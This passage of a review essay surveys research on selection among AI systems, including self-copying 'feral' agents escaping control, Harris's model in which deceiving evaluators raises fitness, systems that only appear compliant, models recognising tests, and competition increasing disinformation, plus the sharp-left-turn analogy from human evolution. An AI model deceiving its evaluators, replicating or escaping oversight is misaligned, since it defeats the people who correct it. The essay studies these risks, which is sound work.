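| 5% | 0.9 |
| 10% | 0.06 |

In this example, dishonesty stops spreading when firms remove about 4.8% of dishonest agents per round. The numbers are invented, but they show that competition can favour either version. Hendrycks's conclusion follows if dishonesty is profitable and hard to detect, and Boudry and Friederich's follows if people detect it often enough and act on it. Firms that profit from dishonest agents may not look hard for them, so detection could depend on customers, journalists and regulators.

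Boudry argues that competition already favours good behaviour, citing the policy analyst Will Rinehart. Rinehart argues that the pressure to release new models has also led developers to build better alignment tools, and that newer models score better on alignment tests. These scores support the domestication account only if the tests measure how models behave in ordinary use. Scores could also rise because models have become better at recognising when they are being tested.

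### Facts and acceptable risk

Much of this dispute is about facts that further research could settle. Researchers can study whether more capable systems are harder to control, how often developers miss dishonest behaviour, and how close current systems are to sustaining a population of copies without human help.

People also disagree about how much damage feral AI systems would do. The April paper likens controlling them to using antibiotics, because any measure that isn't completely effective leaves behind the systems best able to evade it. Quillette notes that after centuries of effort, humans have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. Boudry agrees that feral systems would be hard to eliminate and thinks some will probably escape eventually. He expects well-behaved AI systems to help hunt the feral ones in a long contest like the one between antivirus software and computer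 viruses, which has lasted for decades without a true catastrophe.

Boudry adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. This is weak reassurance, since a species can survive a disease that kills half its members. Another reader of his post made the better point that feral dogs keep many of the traits breeders gave their ancestors, so escaped AI systems might at first remain fairly docile. How long that lasted would depend on how quickly they reproduced and whether docility put them at a disadvantage.

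People who agree on the probabilities could still disagree about what to do. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. They want policy to address the worst outcome that experts consider possible, because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse.

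Boudry replies that precaution can also kill people. He blames it for delays to nuclear power that led to more deaths from air pollution, and for suspensions of a COVID vaccine over blood clots that COVID itself caused far more often. He accepts, however, that a stricter rule may be reasonable for irreversible catastrophes. A policy based on the worst outcome any expert considers possible also gives the most pessimistic expert the most influence.

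How much this disagreement matters depends on the policy. A ban on releasing self-copying agents would do little harm, and Boudry supports one. Complete central control over AI reproduction would do much more, since it would probably end the free distribution of AI models and give great power to whoever was in control. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% might accept only the ban, while someone who gives the same estimate but values open models less might accept both.

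Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have a definite way of telling when a system has become too evolvable. They propose checking five things:

- whether a system can start new copies of itself;
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions;
- whether it has ways of producing variation, such as rewriting its own code;
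- whether rewards, user engagement, market success or survival favour some versions over others;
- whether it has access to the outside world, for example through a web browser or cloud computing.

Many ordinary AI agents probably already have several of these properties. An agent that remembers past work, browses the web and competes for customers has three of them, and may be harmless if it cannot copy itself. Rana and Singh are therefore right to ask whether the properties together form a complete evolutionary loop. They would require developers to keep records of each system's ancestry and to prevent systems from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. They would also require tests of whether a system still accepts shutdown in unfamiliar conditions. But they don't say how many tests a system must pass, or how small the remaining chance of failure must be.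 Regulators would have to set those limits by deciding how much risk to accept.

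## Models and experiments on selection among AI systems

Hendrycks and his critics argue largely by analogy, comparing AI systems to lions, spaniels and web browsers. Other researchers have studied selection among AI systems with mathematical models and experiments. Researchers can use the mathematical models to prove what would happen if AI systems reproduced in certain ways, but the results apply to real systems only to the extent that the assumptions are accurate. The experiments show how selection affected real language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, but only under rules that the experimenters wrote.

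### Systems that design their successors

Harris models a future in which AI systems design the next generation of AI systems. Each program has fixed probabilities of producing various successors, and its fitness is the amount of computing power people decide to give it. People therefore control which programs multiply but not which new programs appear.

DNA mutations are mostly small and random, and a later mutation can roughly undo an earlier one. If the number of possible genotypes is limited, a population of organisms tends to settle into a stable mixture, in which selection for fitter types balances mutation towards less fit ones. A self-designing AI system might produce a successor that has little in common with it, and the number of possible programs is practically unlimited. Harris therefore represents self-design as a tree that keeps branching and never returns to an earlier program.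 Every generation consists of new programs, so the population has no fixed mixture to settle into.

Fitness does not have to rise on such a tree. Suppose each program designs exactly one successor, which receives less computing power than its parent did. People never have two kinds of program to choose between, so fitness can fall towards zero. In the Price equation, the selection term is then zero and the transmission term is negative. Harris admits that it seems odd for a capable system to design worse and worse successors, but a temporary decline could be a necessary step towards a much better design.

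In this model, long-run success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent. Let Z(s) be the amount of a program's descendants after s generations, starting from one unit of the program. The lineage exponent is

**g = the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows**

A lineage's exponent is the average factor by which the lineage multiplies per generation. It equals the geometric mean of the lineage's average fitness over all generations. If average fitness alternated between 1 and 4, the lineage would quadruple every two generations and its exponent would be 2.

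A program with high fitness can have a low exponent. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 and its descendants all have 1.1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and its descendants all have 1.5. A's lineage is three times as large as B's after one generation, but B's overtakes it in the fifth, and after 20 generations A's makes up less than 1% of the total. A system's current popularity can therefore poorly predict whether future systems will descend from it.

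Harris proves that fitness does rise under a condition called η-locking. Every program must have at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only copies of itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness approaches the highest value that any program in the tree can reach or approach, and nearly all running programs end up close to that value.

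To see why, suppose the highest reachable fitness is 2 and a tenth of each program's successors are locked copies. The unlocked programs can multiply by at most 1.8 per generation, because a tenth of their successors join the locked group. Locked copies with a fitness of 1.9 will therefore outgrow them. If an unlocked program with a fitness of 1.95 appears, its locked copies will outgrow those at 1.9. Locking works because a good design survives even if all its redesigned successors are worse.

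Developers do something similar when they keep an old model in service until its replacement has proved better. But in Harris's model a program's fitness never changes, whereas an AI model that customers prefer today may have no customers in two years. The upper limit on fitness also matters, because without it nearly 90% of the programs in this example could have zero fitness at some moments while a few extremely successful ones kept the average high.

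### When deception adds to fitness

Fitness in this model is whatever leads people to allocate computing power to a system, which may differ from what is good for them. In one case Harris considers, fitness is the sum of two parts, one from genuine capability and one from deceiving the system's evaluators. The two parts vary independently, and neither makes the other harder to achieve. With locking and an upper limit on fitness, both rise to their maximum.

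Even a small reward for deception leads to this result. Suppose capability can contribute up to 10 to fitness and deception up to 0.5. Only a system with the maximum of both can reach the highest possible fitness, 10.5. Among systems with maximum capability, the most deceptive would gain 5% on the honest ones each generation and would increase tenfold relative to them in about 47 generations. A smaller reward would slow the spread of deception without stopping it.

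The result depends on deception carrying no penalty. If evaluators caught deceptive systems often enough, as in the earlier example of the sales agents, deception would lower fitness and, by the same mathematics, selection would favour honesty. Harris's proof therefore shows what happens if deception raises fitness on balance, but only observation can establish whether it does.

Harris suggests that people could reduce the danger by allocating computing power according to objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of their own impressions. This would remove the reward for fooling human evaluators, though systems might still exploit flaws in the tests. Objective tests would also be hard to apply to much of the work people want from AI systems, because it usually takes a person to judge qualities such as whether advice to a grieving customer was kind.

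Harris shows that the expected benefit to people settles at the level associated with maximum fitness, provided that the benefit varies smoothly with fitness and the possible harm is limited. If one rare program could cause unlimited harm, the expected outcome could be terrible even if average fitness was high and almost every program was useful.

The model also leaves out communication between systems, strategic behaviour and the reuse of code from several ancestors. Boudry and Friederich point out that real AI development has tangled lines of descent. A developer could combine one system's capability with another's persuasive style in a single step, so both traits might spread faster than they can in the model's tree of descent.

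### Helping humans as insurance

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, show that selection favours helpful AI systems only if people direct some benefit to the systems that help them. If helpful systems make people richer, and richer people run more AI systems of every kind, unhelpful systems gain just as much without giving anything up to help. The novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on us, but the paper shows that dependence is not enough.

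In Lo and Zhao's model, each copy of an AI system either spends part of its resources on a service to people or spends everything on its own replication. They call these behaviours "aligned" and "self-directed", but the terms don't describe the system's goals. Copies in the same lineage share software and infrastructure, so one failure can hit them all at once. If people prefer to restore copies that have been helpful, helping slightly slows a copy's replication in normal times but makes the copy more likely to be restored after a failure.

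Suppose a failure occurs in 2% of generations and helping uses 10% of a copy's resources. Suppose also that people always recognise helpful copies, and that no copy can recover without people. A lineage that never helped would disappear at the first failure, while one in which every copy helped would lose a tenth of its growth in every normal generation. Long-run growth is highest when 20% of copies help, so that the lineage spends 2% of its resources on helping, which equals the chance of a failure.

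More generally, let p be the chance of a failure per generation and c the cost of helping. Let s be the accuracy of human targeting, meaning that people restore a helpful copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. Let a be the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of what people can provide. If people give no rewards in normal times, the share of helpful copies that selection favours is

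**p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)a/(2s − 1)**

or zero if this is negative. The middle term is the loss from restoring copies that did not help, and the last term is the loss from self-repair. With p at 2% and c at 10%, the results are as follows.

| Accuracy of human targeting | Helpful share with no self-repair | Helpful share when self-repair is 10% of human capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% |
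| 95% | 15% | 4% |
| 90% | 8% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% |

Under the formula, selection favours no helpfulness if targeting accuracy is below about 85.5%, even when the lineage cannot repair itself. The same is true once self-repair reaches about 20% of human capacity, even when people target perfectly. An AI system could therefore still get most of its help after failures from people without selection favouring helpfulness towards them.

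If people gave helpful copies enough extra resources in normal times to make up for what they lose by helping, selection would favour a lineage in which every copy helped. At 90% accuracy, this reward would have to be 12.5% of a copy's normal resources. Today's AI market may be closer to this case, because customers already pay for systems that do useful work. But customers pay for what they notice, and a service that benefits the public may bring in no revenue.

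The insurance argument also assumes that copies of one lineage choose independently, although copies of a real model often behave alike. If all copies had to make the same choice, selection would favour either a lineage whose copies all helped or one whose copies never did. In the example above, even with perfect targeting, selection would favour helping only if self-repair were below about 0.6% of human capacity.

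OpenAI's decision to restore GPT-4o after users protested resembles the mechanism in that people brought back a system they liked. It also shows why targeting is difficult, since users' attachment to a model is weak evidence that the model is good for them.

### How the advantage erodes

Selection could remove the dependence on people that makes helping worthwhile for AI systems. Lo and Zhao find that selection eliminates helping if a lineage gets more protection from spending resources on its own backups than from spending them on people. Helping disappears suddenly when systems must spend resources to become independent, but it would decline gradually if self-repair improved without requiring resources.

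Population growth can have the same effect without any new technology. Suppose people can provide only a fixed total amount of restoration, and a lineage's ability to repair itself is 5% of what people can provide per copy. If the AI population slightly more than quadruples, people can provide less than a quarter as much per copy, so self-repair passes the 20% threshold and the incentive to help disappears. A failure that shrinks the AI population can bring the incentive back for a time. But if the population can keep growing without human help, it eventually stays too large for the incentive to return.

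People may also stop directing their help carefully. Checking which systems are beneficial takes effort, but everyone may share the benefits, even people who don't check. Lo and Zhao treat careful and careless people as two heritable types. If the benefits are shared equally, the careful type has fewer descendants and dies out. This is the least convincing part of the model, because people can learn to check AI systems or pay an inspector to do it, whatever their parents did. Lo and Zhao also estimate that one human generation lasts as long as 25 to 120 AI generations, so selection among people would be much slower than selection among AI systems. Free riding could still be a problem, but it would arise from people's choices long before selection among people had much effect.

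Even if selection favours some helpfulness, it may not favour enough for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed AI activity reduces human population growth, and that it does more harm as AI systems become more numerous. In one set of 1,000 simulations with identical starting conditions, humans secured lasting growth within ten human generations in 52% of runs. The outcome depended on when AI systems failed. In the pair of runs that Lo and Zhao compare, early failures held back the AI population long enough for the human population to grow, which increased the reward for helping. AI systems that cannot restore themselves at all never drive humans to extinction in the model, because they collapse when too few people remain to repair them.

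People currently have more direct control, since they can refuse to deploy systems that behave badly. But if people sometimes misjudge systems, overly heavy penalties can favour systems that only appear compliant or that escape control. Good behaviour may also fade after control ends. If people then supported all systems equally, and being fully helpful left a system with 5% fewer successors per generation, the ratio of fully helpful to self-directed systems would fall to about 8% of its starting value over 50 AI generations.

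All these figures come from chosen parameters. Lo and Zhao say that the frequency of shared failures, the accuracy of targeting and the capacity for self-repair are hard to estimate. They describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

### Evolving instructions in a simulated market

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which language models evolved. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any question. In each round, they all had to solve the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

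Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market they paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other they paid 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote, with no fine for errors. Agents that went bankrupt left the population. To replace each one, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable agents and had the model rewrite its prompt "with variation", and the new agent inherited only that prompt.

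Under these rules, where errors cost 500, an agent needed to be right at least 80% of the time to avoid losing money on average. Where tokens cost money, it needed to use no more than 100 per answer. Nobody told the agents or the model that rewrote the prompts about payments or bankruptcy. The agents also had no memory and received no feedback, so they could not have worked out a strategy for surviving.

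The researchers ran a third, neutral condition without payments, in which they randomly chose the parents and the two agents to remove each round. This matters because the model that rewrites prompts may favor certain changes. If it tends to add advice about careful work, for example, accuracy could rise without any selection. Each condition had ten runs, and the table shows the averages.

| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens per problem, round 1 | Tokens per problem, round 25 |
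|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens charged | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy changed significantly in both markets (p = 0.02 for each, corrected for multiple tests). It also rose in the neutral condition, by 29 percentage points. That rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), but it is large, and ten runs are too few to rule out that rewriting tends to improve the prompts. The fairest way to measure selection is therefore to compare each market with the neutral condition in the last round. By that measure, fining errors raised accuracy by 27 points and charging for tokens lowered it by 57, and both differences were significant. Agents also used more tokens where errors were fined, but this may not be due to selection, because token use rose similarly in the neutral condition.

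### Correlated traits

The second market charged only for tokens, yet accuracy collapsed. Pilgrim and colleagues explain this with correlated traits, which change together because they share a cause. A language model is more likely to multiply large numbers correctly if it writes out the steps, and each step uses tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. The correlation was nearly as high in the neutral condition (0.78), so it came from the model rather than from either market.

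Prompts that evolved late in the experiment included "Double-check your calculations" where errors cost money, and "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory" where tokens did. Selection for silence removed the written working that produced correct answers, much as selecting embryos for education could lead the resulting people to have fewer children.

A correlation like this need not hold for other systems. With a calculator, the agents could have given short and correct answers, and charging for tokens might have done no harm. To predict the side effects of a market rule, developers would need to know which traits are correlated in the systems they use. The link between written reasoning and accuracy was already well known, but other links may be much harder to anticipate.

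In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder. In the neutral condition, an average of 6.7 founders still had descendants at the end. When one founder's descendants take over, any feature of its prompt can spread with them, whether or not it helped them survive.

The experiment shows that simple market rules can produce harmful traits that nobody asked for, but not how often this happens in real markets. Customers rarely keep paying for answers they know are wrong 90% of the time, and a firm that noticed could add a fine for errors. The result is most relevant where buyers can't easily check the work, for instance when an agent summarises documents that nobody else reads. Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one kind of task, adjusted some settings after a pilot, and did not let the agents trade or communicate. They also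 set the rules and carried out every replacement, so the agents evolved under human control, as domesticated animals do.

### Cooperation and reputation

An earlier experiment shows that competition can also favour generosity. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of 12 agents play a game in which one agent can give resources to another, which receives twice the amount given. Everyone gains if everyone gives, but each agent does better in the short run by keeping its own resources. No two agents met twice, so an agent could benefit from its generosity only through reputation. Donors could see how much the recipient had given in the previous round and some information about earlier partners.

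After each generation, the richer half of the agents survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Vallinder and Hughes ran the game for ten generations, five times with each of three models that newer versions have since replaced. Cooperation rose across generations in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and it declined with GPT-4o.

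Small initial differences may have determined whether cooperation grew among the Claude agents. In the three runs where it grew, agents gave an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of their resources in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest a threshold below which cooperation fails, though five runs are too few to establish one. When they let donors see only one round of past behaviour, cooperation among the Claude agents grew less. This fits Lo and Zhao's claim that helping benefits the helper only if others can identify who has helped.

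Selection may not have caused all of the increase. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were less generous. Each model's tendencies in writing strategies could therefore explain part of the difference. Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral condition addresses this problem. Vallinder and Hughes's agents were also told the rules and that the best performers would survive, so they could reason about how to succeed. Cooperation among AI systems is also not always good for people, since agents working for competing firms could cooperate to raise prices.

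### Competition for audience approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competing for an audience makes language models less honest. They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another language model simulated an audience of 20 characters, who chose between pairs of messages. El and Zou then trained the two models on the winning messages. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

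Here selection acts on messages, and training passes the tendencies that produced the winning messages to the next version of the model. The table shows results for the second version of the training. The harm measured is misrepresentation of the product for sales, and disinformation for elections and social media.

| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Harmful messages before training | Harmful messages after training |
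|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist language in the election messages and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts. Harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, although the models had instructions to remain truthful. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell by 29% while the model became slightly more popular.

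The paper's abstract reports that a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Both figures come from Qwen, whose disinformation rate rose from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%, so more than 95% of its posts still passed the disinformation check. The abstract's figures for sales and elections combine results from different models or training methods, so they do not show how much dishonesty accompanied a particular gain.

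It is also unclear how much of the harm came from competition. In sales, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 40%, although the model won barely more contests than before. Training itself may have made the model more careless with facts, regardless of which messages the audience preferred. El and Zou compared the trained models with the untrained ones. Training other models on randomly chosen messages would help separate the two explanations, as the neutral condition does in Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment.

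El and Zou tested one result on people. In 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the untrained model's. This confirms that the training made the descriptions more persuasive to readers, but it does not show that false claims were the reason.

Of the results here, these come closest to testing Harris's assumption that deception adds to fitness. They suggest that deception sometimes does, at least when the audience cannot check what it reads. A more direct test would compare messages that differ only in whether a claim is true, and measure how often people choose the false version, both when they can check the claim and when they can't.

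## Whether humans have departed from what evolution selected for

Humans are the only known case of natural selection producing minds capable of science and long-term planning, so some writers on AI treat human history as evidence about how training can go wrong. For millions of years, selection favoured genes that raised inclusive genetic fitness, which is the spread of an individual's genes through its own offspring and its effects on relatives. A child carries half of a parent's genes and a niece a quarter, so helping a sister raise two extra children counts as much as having one more child. Yet people want good food, sex, status and music, and many use contraception to have fewer children than they could raise. If selection for one thing produced minds that want other things, training an AI system to be helpful might produce one with a different goal.

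Most critics accept the modest form of the argument, which is only that this can happen. The ambitious form is that it will happen by default, and that the results will be disastrous once the system is capable enough.

### How the argument developed

Yudkowsky (2007) took the title *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes them as drawing this distinction because selection cannot tailor an individual's behaviour to a specific situation. Selection can only spread dispositions that worked well on average in the past.

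Yudkowsky's main example is taste. Fifty thousand years ago sugar and fat were scarce, so people who enjoyed them ate better and left more descendants. Those descendants still enjoy sugar and fat, although overeating now harms many people in rich countries. Yudkowsky claims that nobody who deliberately set out to maximise genetic fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving. This is an exaggeration, since eating a cookie baked by a prospective partner could improve someone's chances of having children. But he is right that nothing in a taste bud represents descendants, and that people eat cookies because they taste good.

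That post was about human psychology. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) supplied terms for discussing the same idea in machine learning. A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach some goal, and the base optimiser is the process that trained it. The inner alignment problem is how to make the model's goal match the one it was trained on. In these terms, natural selection is the base optimiser and a human is the mesa-optimiser.

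In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares (2022) predicts that an AI system's abilities will at some point extend to many new fields at once, and that its good behaviour will not extend with them. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and compares it to human evolution. Our ape ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and they could not have reasoned about genetic fitness. Humans can, but they invented condoms rather than starting to eat and mate for the sake of fitness.

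Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares, its president, use the analogy again in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' summary (2025), the book argues that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it. In an interview with Clearer Thinking, Soares said that a taste for sweet and fatty food led our ancestors to eat healthily until technology gave their descendants Oreos and Doritos. These foods turned a small gap between what people pursued and what was good for them into a large one.

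The first version of the argument claims only that inherited wants can mislead, and a taste for sugar that is no longer useful shows this. The later versions make the much stronger claim that the gap between what a mind wants and what it was selected for will widen as the mind becomes more capable. The main evidence for that claim is contraception.

### Why selection favours wants for food, sex and status

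If selection depends only on how many descendants people leave, it seems odd that people want anything besides descendants. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) uses a model of a single decision to explain why they do.

Suppose someone can accept or refuse an opportunity, such as a meal that is risky to obtain. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce, which has probability p if they accept and q if they refuse. They don't know p or q, but estimate each from imperfect signals, using the same rule for both. Let δ be their estimate of p − q. Success is worth 1 to them and failure 0, and eating gives them pleasure worth y whatever happens afterwards. They therefore accept when δ + y is above zero.

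Samuelson and Swinkels prove that selection favours the value of y for which

**E(p − q | δ = −y) = 0**

The left side is the true average advantage of eating when the person is exactly undecided. If it were positive, a slightly stronger liking for food would lead them to eat more meals that are worth the risk. If people's estimates are right in such close decisions, the best y is zero, and selection favours people who care only about reproducing. Otherwise, it favours people who also like or dislike eating itself.

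In one of the paper's examples, people who refuse food always have a one in three chance of success. If they eat, their chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and they judge it perfectly. Their guesses about refusing are worthless and also spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Under these assumptions, people succeed most often when their liking for food is worth a third as much to them as success. The table shows how often people succeed, and its last row covers people who learn the true odds of refusing but keep the old liking.

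| What people know about refusing food | Liking for food | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 50.0% |
| Nothing | Best for people who know nothing | 52.5% |
| The true odds | None | 55.6% |
| The true odds | Best for people who know nothing | 50.0% |

The liking offsets nearly half of the loss caused by ignorance, but it becomes harmful once people know the truth. Ignorant people sometimes turned down a dangerous meal because they overrated their chances without it. Informed people know that refusing leaves them only a one in three chance, and the pleasure of eating outweighs that chance, so they accept every meal, however dangerous. This supports Soares's claim that greater understanding can widen the gap between what people do and what selection favoured. It also shows that the gap need not be catastrophic, since informed people with the old liking do exactly as well as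 ignorant people without it.

The strength of a want depends on the mistakes people make in close decisions, not on the thing's average value. Suppose people typically think eating raises their chances by 60 percentage points when it really raises them by 40. They overrate food, yet a liking for it can still help them. On the rarer occasions when they think eating would lower their chances by 10 points, it might really raise them by 5, and the liking gets them to eat. Where people's information is almost worthless, selection leaves them little choice. For example, people can decide not to blink, but only for a few seconds.

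The same reasoning covers sex and status. Samuelson and Swinkels note that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time, and that the figure varies with age and health. Mutations can make sex pleasant far more easily than they can build a brain that knows such facts from birth. People who enjoy sex and know that courtship leads to it will court even if they don't enjoy courtship itself. The link between status and descendants is harder to see. Someone who shares meat today may gain an ally who helps to feed their child ten years later. Few people could trace that chain of causes, but a direct desire for respect leads them to share anyway.

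Wants also help people learn. Samuelson and Swinkels describe a 2001 argument by the economist Arthur Robson that people who cared only about descendants would have too few results to learn from. Someone who tried a new berry would have to wait decades to see whether it led to more grandchildren, but could tell at once whether it tasted good. *Thou Art Godshatter*, another essay by Yudkowsky, makes a similar point about a child who lives through the winter because of fatty food eaten in autumn. Liking fat can lead an ape to eat it even though no ape could foresee this benefit.

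Even wants that look irrational may have increased fitness. People find cashews on the table hard to resist but easily leave them in the pantry. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that our ancestors could judge the dangers of a particular hunt fairly well, because they could see how game and predators changed from year to year. They were much worse at judging the risk of famine after several good years. They therefore did better to trust their own judgement about whether to go hunting, but not about whether to eat meat already in front of them.

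On this account, a mixture of wants was the best that selection could produce in creatures who knew so little. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* says that giving humans a direct desire for genetic fitness "wasn't even an option for natural selection". This weakens the analogy with AI systems that understand human concepts early in training.

### Four ways to measure success

Whether people have departed from what selection favoured also depends on how one measures success. Participants in the debate have used at least four measures, often without saying which.

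| Measure | What counts as success | How people are doing |
|---|---|---|
| Individual inclusive fitness | Passing on more of one's genes than others do, including through relatives | Most people could do much better |
| Gene copies | A large total number of copies of human genes | Very well |
| Numbers of the species | A large human population | Very well |
| Similar descendants | Future people who resemble us in body and mind | Well so far |

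Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, uses the middle two. He argues that humans are a triumph of alignment because they score more than 10,000 times higher than a typical great ape species. The figure is about right for population, since there are more than 8 billion people and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. In his view, real failure would be a species that became too intelligent to reproduce and died out. If that were common, he says, we might find the ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or elephant relatives.

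The absence of ruins from earlier species suggests that none of them built cities, so it provides no evidence about how often city-building species survive. Humans are the only species known to have reached this stage, and they have had reliable contraception for just a few generations.

The commenter TekhneMakre objects that selection favours genes that become a larger share of the gene pool, even if they don't become more numerous. A gene can spread because its carriers have more offspring than their neighbours, even if each extra copy lowers everyone's fertility and the species eventually dies out. A gene can also become more numerous while selection is removing it. If 1% of a billion people carry a variant, and later 0.5% of 8 billion people do, the number of carriers has quadrupled although their share has halved.

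Cannell replies that share alone is an absurd measure of success, because a gene that reduced a population from a million to ten would score perfectly if all ten survivors carried it. This is a good objection to calling that gene successful, but selection would still have favoured it. TekhneMakre is right here because the AI argument concerns what the process favoured. Another reader pointed out that selection also occurs between whole species, but this has had far fewer chances to shape the human brain than selection between individuals in every generation. TekhneMakre adds that if we look at an extreme result and declare that the process was aiming at it, no result could count as a failure.

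Large numbers are also weak evidence of what anyone wants. One of Cannell's readers proposed measuring a species' success by its total body mass. By that measure, cattle do better than humans, because people breed them for food.

Cannell and TekhneMakre continued the argument in a dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). TekhneMakre says that technology gives people power, which is useful for almost any goal, so a growing population does not show that people wanted to spread their genes. This is true of ploughs and steam engines but less true of vaccines and clean water, which reduced child deaths partly because parents badly wanted their children to live. That desire is close to what selection favoured, and population growth is some evidence that it still works.

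Cannell also argues that a population can do well by evolution's standard even if most of its members care little about reproducing, because some care a great deal. He accepts that this argument doesn't apply if a single AI system takes over the world. He compares that case to one medieval person taking over the world by magic, and estimates a 50% to 90% chance that the result would still score reasonably well on genetic fitness. So although Cannell thinks evolution solved alignment, his estimate implies that relying on one mind could carry a risk of failure as high as 50%.

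Other critics favour the last measure. They point out that traits count in heredity, not molecules. If molecules counted, animals could raise their fitness by filling each cell with spare copies of their DNA, which they don't do. Most people want there to be future people like themselves, so on this view humans are largely aligned with selection. But resemblance is a looser standard than descent. If a couple adopt a daughter who grows up to share their humour and politics, they have a similar successor, but the adoption hasn't spread the genes behind their own temperaments.

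### Whether fitness was ever a target

In a 2023 post listed in the review *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Kaj Sotala argues that genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target. Sotala gives the example of a breeder who likes pale moths. Initially, 60% of the copies of a colour gene are the pale version. The breeder lets all the palest moths mate, along with three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the darkest. In the next generation, the pale version makes up 67.5%. On average, each pale copy has left about 38% more copies than each dark one, and this difference in fitness measures how strongly the breeder favoured paleness. But the breeder was trying to get pale moths, and it would be strange to say that they were trying to get fit ones.

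Soot from English factories once made dark moths harder for birds to see, so dark moths spread. When the air became cleaner, pale moths returned. Sotala concludes that selection favours different traits at different times and has no single target. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) gives this some support. It examines four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that under each of them fitness measures the intensity of selection, so the basic theory of evolution can do without the word "fitness".

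Sotala then argues that people still have the motivations that selection favoured in their ancestors, including sexual desire, jealousy and love for their children. He doubts that contraception broke a simple link between sex and descendants. Infants need years of care to survive, so sexual desire alone was never enough to leave descendants, and some hunter-gatherers limited their families through infanticide or neglect. Family size has long depended on circumstances. Farmers, for whom children were useful workers, had larger families than foragers, for whom children were a burden. Sotala also cites a 2022 survey in which only 22% of people neither had children nor wanted them.

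One reader answered that infanticide is a very poor substitute for contraception because pregnancy is dangerous and takes a great deal of energy. Contraception prevents the pregnancy, so it made small families much easier to choose. The survey's standard is also easy to meet. Someone who has one child at 38 counts toward the 78%, but may have had far fewer children than they could have raised.

Sotala is right that selection has no plan, but his moths don't show that fitness is just one description among many. Dark moths spread in sooty towns and pale moths in clean ones because they left more offspring there. Favoured traits led to more descendants whatever the conditions, so it is fair to ask whether people want that result, even though nothing was aiming at it.

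TekhneMakre ends the dialogue with a similar position. He gives up the claim that humans are misaligned with evolution's goals, since evolution is not an agent and has none. He keeps the claim that a process can select strongly for one result and produce an agent that pursues another, and calls such an agent "selection-misaligned". He calls an agent "values-misaligned" if it tramples on the goals of the agent that made it. Humans are only selection-misaligned, but a dangerous AI system could be both, because its developers do have goals.

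Sotala accepts the modest form of the argument, that old wants can lead to new behaviour in new conditions, but rejects the suggestion that human history shows a catastrophic change of direction. People who wiped out smallpox were doing something no ancestor had done, but their motives, which probably included fear of death, curiosity and concern for others, were old ones that an ancient listener would have understood. The case for the ambitious form therefore depends on how far people acting on old wants can depart from what selection favoured, and two thought experiments are meant to measure this.

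### Sperm banks and other tests

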